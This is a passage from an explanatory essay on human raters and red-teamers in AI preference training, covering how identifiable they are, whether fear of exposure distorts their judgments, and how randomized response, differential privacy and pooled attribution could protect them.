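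Chen and colleagues also trained language models to imitate each of the four annotators. Another model compared single imitations with the annotators' own writing and identified the person being imitated at best 32.8 per cent of the time, not far above chance. Groups of imitations were much easier to recognise. A developer with enough of someone's past work might therefore predict roughly how that person would answer questions they had never been asked. The researchers warn against using such models to infer private traits.

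Picking one person out of four is much easier than picking one out of 4,000, and the explanations probably revealed more than labels alone would have. Still, the result weakens the case for relying on a new rater number for each project. A vendor that does this prevents simple matching between projects, but 50 explained judgments per rater in each project might be enough to link some raters' numbers.

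Researchers have fitted such models to far more people, though to predict their labels, not to identify them. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) reports learning the individual tendencies of 5,002 annotators. The paper raises concerns about their privacy and suggests that combining the predictions for many people could reduce the risk.

### Why developers keep identifiers

Deleting all the identifiers would protect raters from most of this, but it would also hide whose judgments the model is learning. In the earlier example, 58 of 100 raters called a joke about immigrants hateful. Without a record of each rater's group, the developer can't tell that nine in ten of the immigrants called it hateful, compared with fewer than half of the other raters.

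Identifiers also help catch fraud. If one person opens ten accounts and clicks at random, the resulting labels look like honest disagreement among ten people. An auditor needs to know which labels came from the same account in order to find that person, and needs the same information to check whether a rater's judgments have shifted after months of disturbing material.

Anonymity can also take away some of raters' rights. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting datasets, includes a sample answer from a project that kept no link between annotators and their responses. The annotators could stop at any time, but they couldn't withdraw labels they had already given, because nobody could trace those labels to them. A worker who disputes a rejected task has a similar problem if the platform can't show which work they did.

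These purposes don't all require the same information:

| Purpose | What it requires | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Paying workers | Name and payment details | Vendor |
| Catching duplicate accounts | An identity check | Vendor |
| Finding careless or drifting raters | A number that stays the same throughout a project | Vendor and developer |
| Comparing groups | The relevant trait, and a way to count each person once | Developer |
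| Withdrawing labels or disputing pay | A key from numbers to names | Vendor |

None of them requires a developer to publish a rater's number beside their age, country and occupation. A developer also does not always need to know which person gave which answer. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) found that survey answers about people's online preferences were very useful for predicting their ratings, without linking each rating to a named or numbered individual. Adding random noise to the data can also hide individuals, though it reduces accuracy somewhat.

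Outside researchers would lose the most if developers stopped publishing persistent numbers. Chen and colleagues couldn't have done their study without them, and critics need them to check whether a few prolific raters dominate a dataset. A developer could publish totals for each group and share individual records only with researchers who agree not to identify anyone. This arrangement wouldn't hide a rater from the vendor, which still holds the key and decides who gets the next task.

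## Does fear of being identified change what people report?

Raters who know that the vendor can look up their votes may misreport what they think if an honest answer could hurt them. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) call the resulting error sensitivity bias.

### When it pays to hide a view

A rater has some reason to answer honestly, such as pride in the work or a wish to improve the model. Let v be the value of that reason, c the harm the rater would suffer if someone connected them with the honest answer, and p the probability that this happens. The rater has an incentive to hide their view if p × c is greater than v.

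Suppose a rater thinks an unwelcome answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing them a $400 project. The expected cost is only 40 cents, but one vote among many thousands hardly changes the model, so answering honestly may not be worth even that much to the rater. Few people do this calculation consciously, but it shows that the bias depends on how much risk raters believe they face. Deleting every name therefore won't make answers more honest if raters don't believe the platform has done it.

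Blair and colleagues set out four conditions for the bias. People must have somebody in mind when they answer, and they must think that this person can find out or guess what they said, prefers a particular answer, and can punish them for giving a different one. If any of these is missing, people have no reason to hide anything. Many comparisons probably don't meet all four conditions. A rater who reads two holiday itineraries, for instance, has no idea which one the client prefers. Bias is more likely when the question is whether a man should give up his job to nurse his father, at least if the guidelines have left the impression that the client dislikes talk of duty.

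### Why more labels don't correct it

In the earlier example about duty to the family, the model learned the wrong preference because a third of the majority hid their view, but a quarter would have been enough. If 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, but a quarter of those who prefer A hide it and choose B, A's observed share is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45 per cent. The gap in reward changes from +0.405 to ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.201, and the model learns to prefer B.

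Random clicks do less damage because they divide evenly between the two answers. They pull the result towards an even split but never past it, so with enough labels the majority's preference still shows.

Collecting more labels doesn't reduce one-sided error, but it makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer. With 100 labels, the margin of error around the 45 per cent is about ten points either way, and a careful developer would treat the question as open. With 10,000 labels, the margin is one point, and the developer can be almost certain of a preference that most raters don't hold. If the developer knew that a quarter of A's supporters were hiding their preference, it could divide 45 by 0.75 to recover the true 60 per cent, but it sees only the reported figure.

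When people hide their views, the majority result is most likely to change on closely divided questions. A 60 per cent majority becomes a minority if more than a sixth of its members report the opposite of what they think. For an 80 per cent majority, more than three in eight would have to do so.

### Moral judgments in front of an audience

Lee, Sul and Kim (2018), in *Social observation increases deontological judgments in moral dilemmas*, gave 48 South Korean students dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one person to save five. They falsely told half the students that, because of a technical fault, two people in another cubicle would watch their answers on a second screen and write them down. They told the other half that the computer would encrypt their answers and keep them anonymous.

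In dilemmas involving direct bodily harm, students who thought they had an audience rejected the harm 64 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the others (d = 0.70). They also took longer to decide, about 3.2 seconds instead of 2.6, and were less confident. In earlier research, people who refused to cause harm struck others as warmer, so these students may have been trying to look kind.

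That result now looks doubtful. With 24 people in each group, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if its size (d) was at least about 0.8. Szumowska and colleagues repeated the study in 2026 and failed to reproduce the result, according to the entry *Social observation increases deontological judgments in moral dilemmas* in FORRT's replication database. Their statistics imply about 156 participants, and they found no sign that an audience mattered more for one type of dilemma than another (p = 0.77). The entry reports only that test, so it doesn't rule out a small shift across all the dilemmas. Failures like this are common. When a project that included Zwaan, Nosek and Errington repeated findings from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, about half held up. The 12-point difference is still weak evidence on its own. *You can't judge me!* also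 reports no effect on moral judgments when the observers were virtual, though participants had little to fear from virtual observers.

Rom and Conway (2018), in *The strategic moral self*, came closer to measuring sensitivity bias because they asked for private judgments as well as public ones. In one experiment, detailed in Rom's dissertation, *Impression Formation and Impression Management*, 200 crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk imagined an interview for a scholarship they badly wanted. Half read that the foundation offering it wanted someone good-natured and helpful, and half that it wanted someone skilled and ambitious. The interviewers then posed a dilemma, and participants rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to cause harm for a better overall outcome.

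Those who faced the foundation that valued kindness gave an average public answer of 4.37, and those who faced the one that valued skill gave 5.40, a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. Their private answers averaged 5.28 and 5.16, and did not differ reliably. The interview apparently changed what people said but not their opinions. The kindness group's public answers were 0.9 points from their private ones, compared with about 0.2 for the skill group. This fits Blair and colleagues' conditions, since people who already held roughly the view they thought the interviewers wanted had little to hide.

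But nobody in this experiment could win or lose a scholarship. Participants also gave their private and public answers one after the other, so they may have guessed the purpose and made their answers differ to fit it. The experiment shows that people know how to adjust a moral judgment for an audience and will say that they would, but not how many do so when a real client is reading.

### How much people hide in surveys

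Political scientists have tried to measure the bias with list experiments, which estimate how common something is without asking anyone to admit to it. The researcher splits people at random into two groups. One group gets a list of harmless statements and says how many are true of them, but not which. The other group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement. The difference between the two average counts estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true. If fewer people admit to it when the researcher asks directly, the shortfall estimates how many hid it.

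One of Blair and colleagues' examples is a survey after Kenya's 2007 election. People who saw four harmless items, such as whether politicians had put up posters in their area, reported that 1.73 applied on average. A second group, whose list also included receiving money from a party or politician, averaged 1.93, so about 20 per cent had received money. A third group, whose extra item was having voted for someone because of the money, averaged 1.96, which implies that about 23 per cent had done so.

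When interviewers asked directly, about as many Kenyans admitted receiving money as the list suggested, but clearly fewer admitted that it had swayed their vote. They seem to have been hiding only the money's influence. The list method is imprecise, though, because its estimates imply that more people were swayed by money than received it, which is impossible. Each estimate has a margin of error of about ten points.

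Blair and colleagues pooled 264 list experiments and compared their estimates with direct answers. A negative number in the table means that people admitted to less when asked directly than the list experiment implied, and a positive number means that they claimed more.

| Subject | What researchers expected people to do | Experiments | Average bias in points | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
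| Selling one's vote | Hide it | 19 | −8 | −13 to −4 |
| Voting in an election | Overstate it | 10 | +7 | −1 to +14 |
| Racial prejudice | Hide it | 9 | +4 | −2 to +9 |
| Religious prejudice | Hide it | 12 | −1 | −7 to +4 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Hide it | 16 | −1 | −8 to +6 |
| Opposition to an authoritarian regime | Hide it | 13 | −8 | −16 to 0 |
| Support for an authoritarian regime | Overstate it | 21 | +14 | +7 to +21 |

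The paper's text misquotes several of its results. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* corrects eleven statements, and none of the corrections affects a conclusion. It also confirms that the paper's table, the source of these figures, was right.

Blair and colleagues were surprised to find almost no average bias in what people report about their prejudices. The finding is relevant here because labeling a joke about immigrants as harmful or harmless resembles answering a survey question about prejudice. People may report these views honestly because they see nothing wrong with them, or the list may not give them enough cover to admit the views they do hide. An average near zero could also conceal two biases that cancel out, since some people hide racist views and others flaunt them.

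If a quarter of A's supporters hide their preference, A's reported support falls by 15 points, from 60 per cent to 45, and the result reverses. A bias that large takes about as much pressure as people feel when they answer questions about a dictator. Across all 196 experiments in which researchers expected people to hide something, the average bias was only 4 points. With that bias, reported support would fall to 56 per cent, and the model would still learn the right preference, though too weakly.

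But averages over many topics can hide large effects. Blair and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 30 to 70 per cent of clinically confirmed drug users underreported their drug use, and much less underreporting than that would reverse a 60 per cent majority. List experiments are also poor at detecting small biases. With 2,000 people, a typical one has a standard error of 4.1 points, against 1.1 for a direct question, and it would need about 28,000 people to match the direct question's precision. Even after pooling, Blair and colleagues think they can rule out only average biases as large as 10 or 15 points for most topics, and a 10-point bias is enough to erase a 60 per cent majority.

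Raters probably have more to fear than survey respondents but less than citizens of a dictatorship. An interviewer who dislikes an answer can only make the respondent feel awkward, a client can stop giving the rater work, and a regime can put people in prison. If this is right, the bias should be largest among raters who depend on one platform for their income, and small among those who rate answers for an hour at the weekend.

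### Being identifiable can also make people careful

People who must answer for their judgments also have a reason to take more care over them. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) tests for both effects in the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its members had long believed that staff erased the tapes of their meetings. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that the archives held transcripts of all the meetings. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish past transcripts, and future ones after a five-year delay.

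To separate the effect of the 1993 change from other changes in the 1990s, Hansen and colleagues compared members with different amounts of experience. They chose experience because newcomers have the most to gain or lose in reputation. They followed the 19 people on the committee at the time of the change, from 1989 to 1997, and estimated how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve.

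Meetings began with a discussion of the economy, for which members could prepare. In this discussion, newcomers came to use more numbers, by 48 per cent of the earlier average, and raised a wider range of topics. Members then debated interest rates in front of Greenspan. In this debate, newcomers asked fewer questions, by 52 per cent of the earlier average, made 34 per cent fewer statements, and sounded less likely to dissent. Newcomers seem to have prepared more thoroughly and argued less.

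To judge which effect was stronger, Hansen and colleagues measured how far other members later took up the topics that each person had raised. Newcomers became more influential by this measure, including on Greenspan, and the researchers conclude that the gain in discipline was at least as important as the loss from conformity. However, colleagues can take up a topic without its leading to a better decision. The evidence of extra preparation is also weaker than it looks, because when the researchers reran the analysis with a made-up date in October 1990, newcomers' use of numbers in the opening discussion rose by a similar amount, although that rise wasn't statistically significant.

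The record of formal dissent is less encouraging. According to Calomiris (2020), the Federal Reserve's governors dissented 208 times between 1957 and 2013, but cast only four of the 76 dissents after 1993. Calomiris thinks members now settle embarrassing disagreements before the meeting. But the presidents of the regional reserve banks cast the other 72 under the same publication rule, so transparency can't be the whole explanation.

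Raters have less to gain from a good reputation than central bankers do, because one careful label rarely makes a career. But the contrast between the two parts of the meeting suggests that being identifiable should help when effort can find a right answer and the reader wants only accuracy, such as when a rater checks whether a chatbot gave the correct dose of a medicine. It should do harm when the task asks for an opinion and the rater can guess which one the reader wants. Pay can also discourage raters from giving their own opinions if they earn more by agreeing with others.

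Attaching names to votes could distort the results more than it improves them. Suppose 60 per cent of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B, and attaching names cuts the share of raters who click at random from 30 to 10 per cent. If nobody hides their view, A's observed share rises from 57 to 59 per cent. If a quarter of A's careful supporters hide their view by voting for B, A's share falls to 45.5 per cent and the preference reverses. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a vendor should be more willing to attach names to answers on factual checks than to votes about religion or family duty.

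### The attacks that nobody submits

A red-teamer can avoid an awkward answer more easily than a rater, since nobody knows which attacks they considered. They may leave out the ones that would look worst under their name, such as a sexual message in a child's voice, and submit a clever trick with computer code instead. Knowing that the prompt was an act makes little difference. In another of Rom's experiments, people who imagined that someone had mistaken their moral choice for its opposite expected that person to judge them by the false version.

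Reputation can also distort testing. Hansen and colleagues describe economic models in which experts who are sure of their ability take unusual positions to look clever. An outside specialist who hopes for credit or a job might likewise prefer an ingenious attack to a crude one, even if ordinary abusers are more likely to use the crude one.

If one tester in 20 would think of a particular attack and try it, the chance that none of 100 independent testers finds the fault is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If nine in ten of the people who think of the attack don't report it, only one tester in 200 submits it, and the chance that the fault goes unreported rises to 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. Adding testers would help here, unlike with the raters' votes, but the developer would need more than 1,000 to get back to 0.6 per cent. Adding testers would not help if the attack were so shameful that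 nobody would submit it.

Anonymity would remove only part of this reluctance. Blair and colleagues point out that people can have themselves in mind when they answer, and no privacy system can hide a prompt from the person who wrote it. This may be why the practitioners in the *PersonaTeaming* study were slower to escalate an attack in the first person than in the third. A tester who holds back out of shame may need a specific assignment more than anonymity, because the idea would then be somebody else's.

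### Testing it on raters and red-teamers

Findings about students, imaginary job applicants, voters and central bankers are only a rough guide to how people who work for AI developers behave. A direct test would randomly assign working raters to label the same items either under their names or untraceably. Both groups would need the same pay, whatever they answered. Vurgun and Vives (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Under Observation*, proposed a partly similar online study of moral choices made under a picture of watching eyes. But a picture doesn't put anyone's future work at risk, so a better test would use a platform where raters hope to keep working.

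The items should include comparisons about values, comparisons on neutral topics, and factual checks with known answers. If fear distorts the votes, the named and anonymous groups should differ on the values questions and agree on the neutral ones. If being named makes people more careful, the named group should do better on the factual checks. The researchers should also count skipped items and ask everyone afterwards who they thought could see their answers, because a rater who didn't believe the promise of anonymity wasn't really in the anonymous group.

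The researchers would need about 390 raters in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 50 per cent on a single comparison. Detecting a fall to 55 per cent would take about 1,500 per group, though having each rater make several comparisons would reduce that number.

With red-teamers, the researchers would count the distinct faults each group found. Before the test, outsiders would rate how embarrassing each type of attack would be if it appeared under the tester's name. If fear of exposure affects what testers report, the anonymous group should find more faults than the named group through embarrassing attacks, but about as many through other attacks.

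## Can models learn from judgments that cannot be traced?

Raters would have less reason to hide a view if nobody could find out who held it. Several methods are meant to ensure this, but each hides a vote from different people, and the vendor is usually the hardest to hide it from.

### Removing names

Replacing raters' names with numbers does not protect them from an employer who holds the logs, and it may not protect them from a stranger either. *When the Majority is Wrong* used a dataset of online comments that listed raters' answers about their race, politics, religion and online habits, but gave no rater numbers. More than 91 per cent of the distinct sets of answers matched only one rater, so the researchers could use each set as a rater number.

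Adding these numbers didn't improve their predictions. On a scale from 0 to 4, their model missed a rater's score by 0.69 points on average with the answers alone, and by 0.74 with the numbers as well. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using part of the same data, found that knowing raters' gender, age, education or sexual orientation brought no significant gain once a model could learn from each rater's own labels. A developer that only wants to predict ratings may therefore need either personal details or a persistent number, but not both.

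A model can sometimes separate conflicting preferences without knowing which rater made each choice. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) simulated people with different goals, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane. Their method finds the few main ways in which the pooled choices differ, then asks a new user questions to see where that user stands. With three simulated users, it predicted preferences correctly 82.7 per cent of the time without numbers identifying the raters and 84.1 per cent with them. With four, the figures were 72.2 and 78.4 per cent. Real raters disagree in many more ways, so leaving out these numbers could reduce accuracy further.

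A vendor can also hand the list of names to a separate organisation that pays the raters but never sees their labels. Neither can then match a label to a name on its own, but the two could still do it together if an important client asked.

### Hiding people in groups

Another option is to publish only totals, for example that 27 of 30 immigrants called a joke hateful. Totals protect people poorly when a group is small or unanimous. If all three Muslim immigrants in a dataset marked a comment as hateful, the total reveals each of their labels. Comparing two totals can also expose one person. If the count drops from 27 to 26 when a rater withdraws her labels, anyone who knows that she withdrew can work out that she called the joke hateful.

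Sakuma and Osame (2017), in *Recommendation with k-anonymized Ratings*, tested a more careful version on the kind of data Netflix published. They put people with similar ratings into groups of at least k and replaced each person's ratings with the group's average. Someone who sees only the averages has at most a 1/k chance of picking out the right member. The protection weakens if they already know one member's ratings. In a group of three, they can remove those ratings from the average, leaving only two people to choose between.

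In some tests, recommendations based on the group averages were more accurate than those based on five to ten of a user's real ratings, apparently because averaging fills gaps and evens out chance differences. But the method groups people who think alike, so the average is also a good guide to what each member thinks. A colleague who knows which group a rater belongs to can use its average to infer her views on religion, without identifying her individual ratings.

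Averages also hide disagreement, which developers increasingly want to study. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that HelpSteer2, an open preference dataset, at first included only the mean of five raters' scores and later added the individual scores.

A model trained on averages can leak them too. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) trained a language model on different regions' average answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll on subjects such as religion and gender roles. An attacker with access to the model's parameters could tell with high probability which region a set of answers came from. This exposes a region's opinions but not any one respondent's.

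The remaining methods add noise, either to each vote before anyone records it or to the calculations that train the model.

| Method | Who finds it harder to learn a vote | Who can still look it up |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers instead of names | Strangers, if nothing else in the data identifies the rater | The vendor |
| Names held by a separate organisation | Whoever sees only the labels | The two organisations together |
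| Only group totals published | Strangers, if groups are large and divided | The vendor and the developer |
| Noise added during training | People who have only the finished model | The vendor and the developer |
| Noise added before anyone records the vote | Everyone, though they still learn a little | Nobody |

### Randomized response

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomized response in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. A rater could use it by tossing two coins before each vote, where nobody else can see. If both land heads, which happens a quarter of the time, the rater clicks the answer they like less. Otherwise they click the one they prefer. Each vote is true with probability q = 0.75, and nobody else can tell whether a particular vote is true, even if the vendor records the rater's screen.

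In the earlier example, 60 per cent of raters prefer the answer about duty to the family. Three-quarters of them vote for it, which makes 45 per cent of all votes. A quarter of the other raters also vote for it because of their coins, which adds 10 per cent. The developer should therefore observe a share of about 55 per cent. Because it knows q, it can recover the true share:

true share = (observed share − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1) = (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.60

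The developer has to make this correction because a reward model trained on the raw votes would learn a gap of ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.201 instead of 0.405, which is the right preference at about half its strength.

The privacy loss per vote is ε = ln(q / (1 − q)), here ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Seeing a vote can therefore change the odds of what its author thinks by a factor of at most e^ε, or 3. Before the vote, the odds that a randomly chosen rater prefers the answer about duty are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If the rater votes for that answer, the odds rise to 4.5, a probability of 82 per cent. If the rater votes against it, they fall to 0.5, or 33 per cent. In either case, a suspicious client who sees the vote learns something about the rater's opinion but can't be sure of it.

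The coins make the estimate less precise. With n honest votes, the variance of the estimated share is 0.6 × 0.4 / n, or 0.24/n. With the coins, it is 0.55 × 0.45 / (0.5² × n), or 0.99/n. The developer therefore needs 0.99/0.24, or about 4.1, times as many labels for the same precision. If 100 honest raters could estimate the share to within ten percentage points, it would take about 410 raters using the coins to do the same.

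The method also depends on raters following the coin flips. Someone who fears losing work over a vote for duty may refuse to cast one even when both coins land heads, which brings back the one-sided error. Software could switch the answers instead, but if this happens on the vendor's page, the vendor can also keep the original answers.

### Why a person is harder to protect than a vote

Randomized response is the simplest case of differential privacy, a standard that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. A procedure meets it if changing one piece of data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Many methods also allow a tiny probability, δ, that the guarantee fails. The guarantee depends on what counts as one piece of data. Label-level protection covers a single vote, while person-level protection covers everything one rater contributed.

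The basic rule for combining privacy losses is to add them. If one person casts 50 votes with q = 0.75, the total can reach 50 × 1.10, about 55. The odds could then change by a factor of up to 3⁵⁰, about 7 × 10²³, a bound that guarantees almost no privacy.

That is the worst case, but votes on a single theme come close to it. A rater who prefers the religious answer in all 50 comparisons will vote for it 37.5 times on average, while one who always prefers the secular answer will vote for the religious one 12.5 times. The chance that the first rater casts 25 or fewer religious votes is about 1 in 8,000, so anyone who counts the votes can tell the two raters apart. If the 50 votes were on unrelated matters, counting them wouldn't help, and each vote would keep its own protection.

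The vendor could instead divide a total privacy loss of 1.10 among the 50 votes, which allows 0.022 per vote. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the formula for converting a privacy loss back into a probability, q = e^ε / (e^ε + 1). At 0.022, q is only 50.5 per cent, and the developer needs about 8,600 times as many labels as it would without noise.

When the total privacy loss per person is fixed, collecting more votes from each rater makes the result less accurate. If 1,000 raters cast one vote each with a privacy loss of 1.10, the margin of error is about 6 points. If they cast 50 votes each with the same total loss per person, it is about 40 points. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) derives the same pattern for reward models. Under randomized response with person-level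 protection, its bound on the error grows with the number of labels per rater. Spreading sensitive questions over many raters therefore protects them better than giving many such questions to a few. Developers often do the opposite, as with Anthropic's HH, where raters averaged nearly 1,500 comparisons each.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues also built a method that protects all of a rater's labels with less loss of accuracy. The developer keeps the true votes, but at each training step it averages the changes that each rater's votes would make to the model. It then drops raters whose average is far from the others' and adds noise to what remains. The remaining raters agree closely, so less noise is needed to hide any one of them.

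They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 users and 50 labels each, and had GPT-4 compare the results with those of a model that had no preference training. At ε = 3, the better private model won only 39 per cent of the comparisons, so the noisy training had made it worse. At ε = 8 it won 63 per cent, but the privacy guarantee at that level is weak because e⁸ is almost 3,000.

Dropping unusual raters is also a problem in safety work. The method drops any rater whose average is close to the averages of fewer than half the other raters. If 30 of 100 raters are immigrants who consistently judge jokes about immigrants differently, the method could drop the people whose judgment the developer was looking for.

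### What private training costs

Most recent methods give weaker protection than this and lose less accuracy. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) present PrivDPO, which protects single votes from someone who has the finished model or its intermediate versions. They measured how much training improved an attacker's guesses about votes in the training data, beyond any improvement on new comparisons. On three datasets, this advantage was between 7 and 10 percentage points after ordinary direct preference optimization and less than one point with PrivDPO.

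In this kind of training, a vote only determines how far the model moves along one line, towards one answer and away from the other, so PrivDPO adds noise to that step alone. If the correct step is 0.3 and ε is 1, the model moves 0.88 in the right direction 73 per cent of the time and 1.28 in the wrong direction the other 27 per cent. The average is still 0.3, so the errors tend to cancel out over many votes.

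On Anthropic's HH data with ε = 1, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with PrivDPO favoured the answer people had preferred in 63.6 per cent of test comparisons. The model scored 64.8 per cent when trained without privacy and 60.3 per cent with plain randomized response, which Jiang and colleagues ran without correcting for the flipped votes. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so PrivDPO kept about 92 per cent of the non-private model's margin over guessing, and randomized response kept about 70 per cent. The loss can be larger when models write their own answers. At ε = 0.5, GPT-4.1 chose the private models' answers over those of their non-private counterparts between 40 and 49 per cent of the time.

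This guarantee assumes that the prompts and answers are public and that training uses each vote once. It covers each vote separately, and Jiang and colleagues leave protection for all of a rater's votes together to future work. If a rater casts 50 votes with ε = 1 each, the total ε for that rater is 50.

Two other methods protect the whole record, meaning the prompt, both answers and the vote. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) replaces the real data with invented comparisons. The method sorts the real records into clusters of similar preferences and trains a noisy reward model on each. A chatbot then writes five answers to each of many public prompts, and one of the reward models picks the best and worst. A model trained on these comparisons beat the human-preferred answers in the HH dataset 56.5 per cent of the time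 with ε = 2 and 57.5 per cent without noise. Attackers trying to tell whether a record from another dataset was in the training data did hardly better than chance.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, add noise only while training the reward model, which then picks the best of several answers from an unchanged chatbot. The reward model agreed with HH's raters on 58.9 per cent of test comparisons at ε = 0.5 and 59.7 per cent at ε = 2. Because agreement barely rose as the noise fell, they think the reward model's simplicity limited its accuracy.

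Both methods still protect one record at a time. A rater who contributed 50 would again have to add up the losses.

A small loss of accuracy can also mean that there is hardly any privacy. Qi and colleagues found that randomized response beat noisy training at most settings and came close to the results without noise as ε approached 10. But on a question with four possible answers, randomized response at ε = 9 changes fewer than one label in 2,000, which is on average less than one of the 1,500 labels in their training set. The model does as well as one trained without noise because its labels are practically the same. The labels were also the typical answers of whole groups, which are easier to obscure than one person's votes.

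### Attacks written in free text

None of this helps red-teamers much. A vote has only two possible values, so the rater could plausibly have meant the other one, but an attack in which a tester poses as a groomer has no opposite to replace it. The text may contain the tester's habitual phrases, and the idea behind it may require knowledge few people have. Cho and Sun give the example of a prompt from a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who has early-onset Parkinson's disease and asks about changing medication. The prompt contains no name, but very few people fit the description.

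Differential privacy also conflicts with the purpose of a red-teaming report. It limits how much any one record can change the model, but a report of a serious fault should change the model even if it is the only one. The developer's engineers have to read the attack to understand the fault, so noise added during training comes too late to hide the attack from them.

A tester can hide some of their writing style by having a language model rewrite the attack in plain wording before they submit it. The model has to run on the tester's own computer, because otherwise whoever runs it receives the original. Some attacks work only with particular wording, so the tester must check that the new version still succeeds. Even a perfect paraphrase preserves the idea, so if an attack relies on an obscure chemical reaction, readers will still suspect the team's only chemist.

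Pooled attribution hides the author among colleagues. Ten testers submit their attacks under one team name, which is all the client sees. If nothing in the text identifies the author, an outsider has a one in ten chance of guessing correctly. As with Sakuma and Osame's groups, the protection shrinks when the outsider knows more. If a calendar shows that seven of the ten were on holiday, the chance rises to one in three. The platform's logs may also show whose computer sent the attack.

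Pooling should make testers less reluctant to submit embarrassing attacks, but it can also reduce effort. If a team shares a $1,000 reward equally among ten people, the finder gets $100, and so does each of the other nine, even if they did nothing. Hourly pay doesn't depend on who finds an attack, though some testers may still leave the hard work to colleagues.

### Keeping out careless and malicious raters

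Anonymity could also make it harder to catch people who click at random or try to sabotage a model, because some common checks rely on linking labels to people. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset of judgments about whether AI agents leak private information, reviewed annotators with many flagged answers and deleted all submissions from those confirmed to be bad. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates how attentive each user is and uses the estimate to filter the data. Neither method works if labels from the same person cannot be linked.

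Other checks don't require the rater's name. The interface for *PrivacyAlign* required explanations of a minimum length and warned raters when their answers contradicted one another. It also had them commit to a judgment before it showed them a neutral, AI-written comparison of the two responses, and then let them correct oversights.

A vendor can do most of the remaining checks before it separates identities from labels. Raters first work under their own names on factual items with known answers, and the vendor checks their identity to make sure nobody has two accounts. Those who pass receive a random code for one batch of, say, ten sensitive comparisons. The vendor must not know who has which code. Raters could draw codes from a box, or the vendor could use a blind signature, a cryptographic method for approving a code without seeing it. The vendor pays everyone the same amount per batch,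 so it doesn't need to match codes to people afterwards.

The code replaces the rater's number only for that batch. If the batch is bad, the vendor can delete all ten answers together, and a rater can quote the code to withdraw labels. The vendor can still check for fatigue or desensitization by giving raters new test items under their own names every few weeks. Short batches also limit the privacy loss. With coins, the total loss is about 11 for ten votes instead of 55, provided nobody can link one batch to the next. That guarantee is still weak if all ten votes are about religion, so mixing the subjects would be better.

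Raters shouldn't use the coins on test items. With the coins, a perfectly careful rater gets 15 of 20 items right on average, and someone who clicks at random gets 10. If the pass mark were 13, about 10 per cent of careful raters would fail and 13 per cent of random clickers would pass.

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) distinguishes between bad votes that enter before the noise and those that enter after it, which also affects the result. Suppose that one rater in ten is a saboteur who always opposes the answer about duty, and that 60 per cent of the others prefer it. If the saboteurs follow the coins, the corrected share for that answer is 54 per cent, the same as in an ordinary vote. If they ignore the coins, the observed share is 49.5 per cent and the corrected share is 49, so the answer loses its majority, because the correction doubles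 the effect of every vote that skipped the noise. Software that applied the noise on the rater's own device would prevent this, if both raters and the vendor trusted it.

These checks won't catch a saboteur who answers the factual items honestly and lies only about values. Attaching names to judgments wouldn't reliably catch that person either, because there is no answer key for questions such as whether a man should give up his job to nurse his father.

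## Do pay and quality checks reward hiding one's own view?

Even without an answer key, a vendor has to decide which raters are careful enough to keep. The checks it uses affect raters' pay, and some of them reward raters for matching someone else's answer.

### How vendors check raters

One check is to mix in test items with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study a contract that gives everyone base pay and a bonus to those who do well enough on the test items. They conclude that these items should have nearly certain answers and look like the rest of the work. In their experiments on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies, such items revealed more about how raters were working than the usual survey method of telling people to tick a particular box.

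Hardly anyone disagrees with the answer to a good test item, so the item itself puts little direct pressure on raters to hide their opinions. But because test items are disguised as ordinary questions, a rater may suspect that the question about the man nursing his father is also a test, and look for the answer the vendor wants. A vendor could reduce this worry by promising to test raters only on clear cases.

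In an audit, a reviewer judges some of the rater's items again and counts disagreements as errors. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, call this the workhorse of the industry and explain why it works badly for preferences. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer the answer about duty, and the rater and the reviewer are both honest. The chance that both prefer it or neither does is 0.6² + 0.4², so they agree 52 per cent of the time. Someone who flips a coin agrees with the reviewer 50 per cent of the time. The reviewer would have to check about 4,900 such items to have an 80 per cent chance of telling an honest rater from one who flips a coin.

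The paper proposes checking raters against themselves instead. If a vendor repeats ten questions and requires at least eight matching answers, careful raters who repeat their own answer nine times in ten pass about 93 per cent of the time, while raters who flip a coin pass only about 5 per cent of the time. But a rater who always votes against duty to please the client would also pass, because their answers are consistent. Both papers treat a bad rater as someone who answers partly at random, so neither covers a careful rater who hides a view.

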